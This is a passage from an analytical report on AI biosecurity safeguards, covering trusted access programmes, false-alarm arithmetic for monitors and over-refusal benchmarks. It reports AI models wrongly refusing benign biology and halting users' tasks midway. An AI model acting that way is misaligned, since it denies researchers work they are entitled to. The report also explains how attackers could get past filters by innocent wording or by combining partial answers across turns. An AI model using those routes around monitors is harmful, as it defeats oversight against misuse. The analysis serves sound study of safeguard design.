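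It would also be a mistake to count a user's stated profession against them, because someone who says she teaches microbiology usually does. The list of manipulation signs used by Miah and colleagues might lead to this mistake.

An unverified claim about a user's background can still help the model pitch its answer at the right level, and if the information is low-risk, a false claim does little harm. Over a long conversation, a monitor can also check the claim against everything else the user writes. A self-described virologist who doesn't understand basic virology terms has probably lied, although one who does may only have read a textbook. Even when it is consistent with the rest of the conversation, an unverified claim falls far short of justifying help that a developer would refuse to a stranger.

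Verification catches users who lie about their jobs, but it doesn't reveal their purpose. The people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, so a credential check might well have confirmed everything they said about their jobs.

### Trusted access

Anthropic concluded from the cases that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, so it can't allow all the benefit while preventing all the harm. The company now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities. Weber also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. He is much surer than Anthropic about what the scientists were doing, but one can accept the policy without accepting his reading of the cases.

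Developers have built several such programmes in the past year. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's ordinary models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how to apply for a specialised one. OpenAI has set out separate arrangements for selected institutions in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* and for biodefence in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

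| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals, with Mythos reserved for vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations whose mission fits the research | Mainline models for approved biology work |
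| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements, and US university labs through a separate plan | OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences |
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and government partners | Advanced capabilities for building biodefence tools |

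These arrangements are new and still changing. In June, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that OpenAI had opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. In late August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models while it enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. By November, vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

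OpenAI has published the most detail about what it checks. An applicant for its biology programme must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for the organisation. The research must match the institution's mission, and the customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application, which can include vaccine development, clinical work, laboratory support and scientific education under an institution's supervision.

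On the application form, applicants also confirm that their organisation has channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest employee at an honest institution. However, applicants largely confirm them by ticking boxes, so much of their value depends on how often OpenAI asks for proof, which the terms allow it to do at any time. Unlike a false statement in a chat, one on the form has consequences because it breaches the contract.

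Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos models by default. It is also developing a system that runs automated safety checks on conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure, which would suit a drug company that wants to keep data about its unpublished molecules off other companies' computers.

Trusted access therefore shifts the problem of judging intent rather than solving it. The provider asks whether an identifiable institution will vouch for the user, instead of what the user wants. That question is easier to answer and helps against a lone impostor, but it is less useful against a state programme. Biopreparat could have confirmed the name, job and supervisor of every scientist it employed, and the research in the bird flu case took place in a credible institutional setting. To keep out a programme like that, the provider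 has to judge the institution itself, which is closer to an intelligence agency's work than a software company's.

### Who is left out

Organisations with lawyers and compliance staff will have the least trouble with these forms. A two-person start-up may do excellent science but have nobody to name as its head of insider threat monitoring. Independent researchers and most hobbyists have no institution to vouch for them. Students can qualify for OpenAI's programme only through an institution that supervises them, so someone teaching himself biology has no obvious way to qualify.

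An access programme can be open to individuals as well as organisations. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, verified security professionals can join the company's cybersecurity programme on any paid plan, including the Pro plan that individuals buy. For Mythos in biology, Anthropic refers to vetted organisations. The company may well have judged that a mistake in biology would be worse, but that judgement puts independent biologists at a disadvantage.

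Location excludes more people than paperwork does. OpenAI's separate route for university laboratories is open only to those in the United States, so a laboratory elsewhere needs the backing of an eligible organisation with a business agreement. Scientists in countries where a provider offers no service can't apply. Most of the projects in Anthropic's sweep were ordinary research by people linked to institutions in hostile states, and there is no form they could use to show that their work is harmless.

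### When do providers tell the authorities?

A provider that suspects a user can refuse, investigate or ban, but none of these involves anyone outside the company. Anthropic writes that in a simpler world, where malicious users stated their aims, it would report them to the relevant authorities. In the chikungunya case, nobody had stated a malicious aim and Anthropic did not claim to know of one, but it still shared what it found with government authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days of the ban, so there was a practical reason to involve people who can do more than close an account.

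The general standard for reporting to authorities is loose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says only that the company shares what it has learned with governments, other investigators and the public when relevant. OpenAI's 24-hour rule requires customers to notify OpenAI and doesn't mention the police. Anthropic sees law enforcement as a response for the most extreme cases, and expects early insight into dual-use research to help mainly with policy and advocacy.

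Companies have understandable reasons to avoid a stricter rule. If a user has threatened a particular person, the police have someone to protect and a suspect to visit. A scientist's ambiguous grant application gives them much less to act on, and a mistaken report could end her career. If the research is state-supported, the company must also decide which government to tell. Her own may be funding the work, and another might treat her as a weapons scientist because of a few chats. Anthropic left the names out of its public report partly because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

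## How many benign users are refused, and how can that number be lowered?

Bans and reports to the authorities affect very few people, but far more get a refusal when they ask an ordinary biology question. Because malicious users are so rare, nearly everyone a monitor stops is innocent, even when the monitor is accurate.

If ten of a million conversations are malicious, a monitor that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be malicious. Catching all ten would add only one true alarm, so lowering the false positive rate would help far more. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, although more than nine in ten flagged users would still be innocent.

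In that example the monitor judges each conversation once. Many monitors decide again at every turn, which gives a long conversation more chances to go wrong. If each turn has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is about 4.9 percent:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

### Why long research conversations suffer most

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is an average over all users, most of whom never discuss pathogens and have almost no chance of setting off a biology classifier. If 1 percent of turns concern biology, and nearly all the false alarms fall on those turns, a biologist has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm on each turn about biology.

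| Chance of a false alarm per turn | At least one in 10 turns | In 50 turns | In 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |

False alarms in a real conversation aren't independent. A classifier that stops one question about growing bacteria will probably stop the next one too, so false alarms affect fewer conversations than the table suggests. But the users who are affected can't just rephrase one sentence and carry on.

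A refusal also does more harm when it comes late in a conversation. At turn 2 it wastes a minute, but at turn 150 it may leave an analysis half-finished, and a system like THRD will then refuse everything else in the conversation. The loss can be even greater in automated research. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model runs a chain of protein-design programs, a refusal at any step ends the whole run. It cites an earlier test with such programs in which three of six leading models refused every task.

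### What an average can hide

Anthropic's early figures fit this pattern. Its January 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say these refusals, together with the computing the classifiers required, made the system less practical to deploy. The same project reported that the classifiers blocked an additional 3.4 percent of chemistry queries, about nine times the rate for ordinary traffic.

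The newer system flagged 0.05 percent of queries in its background trial, or about 500 in a million, down from 3,800. That figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, and it doesn't separate chemists and biologists from other users. The project's classifiers also screened for weapons content, a much narrower category than dual-use biology.

Fable 5 launched with far broader rules, and its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with a rate per query. At 0.05 percent per query, a session of 50 queries would have about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one flag, so the gap between the two systems is smaller than it looks. A bigger problem is that most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so a developer could interrupt nearly every biologist and still report a rate below 5 percent. Something close to that probably happened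 with Fable 5, since Anthropic said at launch that it was sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

### How BioTIER scores a model

Measuring over-refusal in biology requires deciding which questions deserve an answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio did this for its benchmark. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one. The prompts belong to three tiers.

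| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about sensitive subjects | Everybody |

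A model gets one score for the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it refuses, and another for the share of the 144 Related Biology prompts that it answers. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and gave each model every prompt ten times. Where the service hadn't blocked the reply outright, three other language models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. These are some of the results from spring 2026:

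| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of the benign prompts, and nearly all the serious over-refusal came from Anthropic's best-protected models. Most of the benign prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were about sensitive subjects. SecureBio describes these refusals as errors of judgement at the edge of risk, which suggests that a developer could prevent many of them by drawing the boundary between benign and risky requests more carefully.

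When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5 percent of hazardous prompts, up from 45.5 percent, while its score on benign prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Almost all the new refusals were blocks by the service around the model. Adding a filter therefore doesn't always block many more students, at least up to that level of protection. But no model in the study refused more than 90 percent of the hazardous prompts without also refusing at least 10 percent of the benign ones.

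SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers runs from 6 October to early November. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 percent of the 144 benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7 percent a week later. It refused around 99 percent of the hazardous prompts both times. The improvement again came from the safeguards around the model, so Anthropic had evidently made its filter more precise without a visible loss of protection.

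Opus 5.5 still refused about 62 of the 144 benign prompts after that improvement. Based on the score OpenAI reported, GPT-6 Astra would refuse about 7. But GPT-6 Astra also let through 17.1 percent of the hazardous prompts, compared with about 1 percent for Opus 5.5, so a developer who feared a pandemic might prefer Anthropic's choice. Grok 4.7 became more permissive during the same month. Its refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5 percent to about 80 percent, and it answered slightly more benign prompts.

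### Single prompts and shifting labels

BioTIER tests single prompts. Marshall and colleagues plan to try it on conversations but haven't yet, so no score in either table measures how a model handles combined answers or how often it interrupts a user at turn 40.

As a rough estimate, if refusals were independent, somebody who asked GPT-6 Astra ten questions like BioTIER's benign ones would have a 38 percent chance of at least one refusal. For Opus 5.5 in November, the chance would be above 99 percent. Most students would be refused less often, because BioTIER deliberately includes many questions close to the boundary. Earlier turns could also raise or lower the chance of a refusal. After several sensible questions about a vaccine, a monitor that reads the history might be less likely to flag the next one, or it might classify the series as a build-up.

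A conversational version would need long benign conversations in which biologists ask about their real work. It would also need a rule for what counts as an error when a model answers nine questions and refuses the tenth. Scoring each turn separately would give a 10 percent refusal rate, even though the refused question may have been the only one that mattered to the user.

BioTIER's over-refusal score, like Anthropic's own count of false positives, leaves out some of the burden on scientists. Verified researchers may have good reason to ask the 149 prompts in the middle tier, which make up more than a third of the prompts a public model should refuse.

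To try to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the task, Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 protein-design requests in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same and only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein to one from a serious pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent across 19 models.

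The models were compared using Youden's J, which is the share of harmful cases a test catches minus the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the dual-use requests, so its extra refusals were evidently falling on people with harmless targets.

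Youden's J gives equal weight to the rate of missed attacks and the rate of refused benign users, so developers should not choose a biology safeguard by that number alone. It is more useful for spotting changes that refuse more benign users without catching more attacks.

In this test, 99.8 percent of Anthropic's refusals carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the access system produced the refusals, rather than the model reasoning about each case. If so, Anthropic would have to correct the classifier, and training the model to be more helpful would make little difference.

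Another test, BioSecBench-Refusal, suggests that some filters respond too strongly to the wording of a request. It contains 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One likely reason is that honest biologists name the organisms they work on, while the hazardous tasks are worded to look innocent.

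### What scientists have complained about

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, bede.im, 2026) gives an unusually well-documented example of a benign user being refused. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models to research a soap-like plant compound that laboratories use to break open the human cells in a patient's sample, so they can remove the human DNA and look for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Quick rated two of the open-weight models highest, and one of them cost five cents to use.

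The example shows that a refusal sometimes just sends a researcher to another company, in this case to models that refuse far less, though one question and one grader can't establish which model is best. Constantinides also found the safeguards erratic. In one week, Opus refused to say what a k-mer is (a short genetic sequence of fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of viruses that cause disease.

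Some people triggered the biology filter while doing other kinds of work. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to rewrite salmon, a program that measures how active genes are, in another programming language. This was a software engineering task, but Fable 5 flagged the request at once and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already used Opus models for similar rewrites, so he could probably still get the work done, but he had no reason to pay for Fable 5, the stronger model.

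Complaints about refusals often involve long tasks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that harmless requests set off Fable 5's safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped halfway through a task. A user who posted *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* on OpenAI's forum had relied on Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before an August deadline, but it stopped and displayed a notice inviting eligible researchers to apply for trusted access.

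Constantin reported in July that Claude had also blocked public health researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a virus that people usually catch from rodents. In the Hacker News post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell says that Claude Opus 4.7 paused a chat after a one-line question about how to develop a hantavirus vaccine. An anonymous post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Opus 4.7's poor score on BioTIER's benign prompts.

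Complaints don't measure how often benign users are refused, because people who get a good answer rarely write about it. Some complainants also have a stake. For example, LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who describes his daily experience with AI in May as "one of frustration" and who helped write the benchmark that the article announces. But complaints are good evidence of which requests fail, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show. A developer who learns that the filter stops software rewrites knows what to add to the list of permitted content.

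### How the developers replied

The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared the day after Fable 5's launch. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. It had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, most of whom had no interest in biology, for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

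To improve the classifier, Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and restricted content to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some very probably harmless questions because they resemble risky ones.

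These changes produced the 85 percent cut in biology-related fallbacks, Anthropic's term for cases where a weaker model takes over. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, gives the same percentage for a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It adds that requests involving life sciences research and development still go to the Opus models. The change has therefore helped students and patients a lot but professional biologists rather little.

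The improvement also didn't prevent new refusals for users of the next Opus model. Opus 5.5 launched with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, and its users met refusals they hadn't met with Opus 5. As models get stronger, developers may keep releasing them with broad restrictions and narrowing those restrictions over the following weeks. SecureBio's figures suggest that the narrowing can be quick once it starts. A scientist who builds a long project around one model would benefit from advance notice of such changes, or at least from a chance to test the new safeguards before the old model disappears.

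### Making a false alarm cheaper

Better classifiers reduce the number of false alarms, but some harmless requests will always look like harmful ones. Developers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. If a thousand conversations are wrongly blocked and each block wastes an hour, honest users lose 1,000 hours. If users instead have to answer a question that takes two minutes, ten thousand of them can be interrupted for a total of only about 333 hours. Developers can therefore use a milder response on weaker evidence, provided that it still hinders attackers.

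A model can give a general answer that leaves out the working details. OpenAI calls this a safe completion, and it trains its models to judge whether the reply would be safe instead of just deciding whether to answer or refuse each request.

Existing tests are poor at measuring how much this helps. Because BioTIER counts generic answers as refusals, a developer could replace every flat refusal with a useful general explanation and get the same score. Weidener and colleagues used a finer scale and found that nine of 18 leading models often gave partial help with caveats on dual-use requests. Those answers could be sensibly restrained or dangerous despite the caveats, depending on what the model left out.

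A separate classifier can also undo the benefit. The user whose Codex task stopped overnight asked for whatever part of the answer the rules allowed and got the same notice again. A simple block can't produce a partial answer, so the model would need an instruction to write a new, more general answer.

A user may be able to combine partial answers into something dangerous. If a recipe consists of four facts and a model gives three, leaving one out at random, a user who asks twice has a three in four chance of getting all four, because the second answer will probably omit a different fact. If the model always withholds the same fact, asking again won't reveal it. To do that reliably, the safeguard needs a record of what it has withheld.

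### Asking a question or becoming more careful

A clarifying question inconveniences an honest user very little. The closest thing to a test of whether such questions reduce over-refusal is the monitor by Guo and colleagues. Its over-refusal was low, but asking about the user's purpose was only one of its possible responses, so the result doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

Asking users for an explanation wouldn't have helped in some of the cases above. Quick's prompt already said that he was interested in clinical work, and Patro had written detailed instructions for his software, but the safeguard didn't make good use of this information. Even if a user gives a plausible explanation for each of ten small questions, the monitor still has to assess what the answers would make possible together. Asking about the project as a whole would be more informative, because a single explanation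 has to fit every question.

In a cautious mode, the model keeps answering but gives less detail once the conversation shows some warning signs. TRACE and THRD both have a setting like this between a full answer and a refusal. It suits aggregation better than most mild responses because it depends on the conversation's history and affects all later turns. If the bakery assistant became less exact after the second question about the house loaf, its later answers would be too vague for the customer to finish the recipe.

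The same persistent caution is unfair to an honest researcher, who may get worse answers for hours without knowing why. Neither test of these two systems measured this, since both checked over-refusal with single prompts. Telling users about the change would let them explain themselves or start again, but it would also alert an attacker that the monitor had flagged something. A developer could let the caution fade after a run of ordinary questions, but a patient attacker could then ask ordinary questions until it faded.

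### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic's fallback keeps the conversation going, and the company argues that a reply from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable. That is surely true for an everyday medical question, but researchers lose more. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on a test of computer-based scientific research tasks, while Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent. The test covers more than biology, but the gap roughly indicates what a scientist loses when the system hands a difficult task to Opus.

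Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse only to the extent that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. The notice pell received included an option to continue the chat with Claude Sonnet 4. That old model refused 28.1 percent of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, compared with 95.5 percent for the model that had paused. This fallback can still be sound if Sonnet 4 has much less of the dangerous knowledge, which was Anthropic's reason for giving it lighter protection.

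Handing requests to a weaker model works less well against aggregation, where a user combines answers from several turns. The user keeps every answer the stronger model has already given, and may need only something simple that the weaker model can supply. Before handing over a request, the system would have to consider both how difficult the request is and what the weaker model's reply would add to the earlier answers.

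### Review and appeal

A human reviewer can read the whole conversation, look up an unfamiliar method and recognise a thesis, but companies can't offer this to everyone because it would take too many reviewers. In the opening calculation, a million conversations produce 1,009 alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 168 hours, or a month for one person. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would need about 2,100 reviewers with expert knowledge of biology.

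An automated second check reduces the number of conversations the reviewer has to read. If it removed 95 percent of the false alarms and lost one of the nine true ones, the reviewer would have about 58 conversations to read instead of 1,009, and roughly one in seven would be malicious. Reading them would take less than ten hours per million conversations. The check would have to read the same history as the reviewer, or it would discard conversations in which each turn looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous.

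Even quick review comes too late for a researcher whose overnight run has already stopped. It is better suited to restoring access and preventing the same mistake next time, which the company can do only if it knows about the mistake. The notice pell saw included a way to send feedback, which is some help, but without any promise that someone would reconsider the request. OpenAI's appeals cover deactivated accounts, a much more serious matter than a single refused question. A reasonable compromise would be to offer review to people whom the safeguard stops repeatedly on one project, since they lose the most and have the longest record for a reviewer to examine. Trusted access does something similar in advance for those who qualify.

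Correcting mistakes also conflicts with privacy. Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly to detect false positives, and a company that deletes conversations immediately can't review its classifier's mistakes. Anthropic is developing a storage system for business customers in which the customer's own staff would do any human review by default. They can find out in minutes whether a colleague's project is real, which an outsider might never be able to do, but their review offers no protection if the institution itself means harm.
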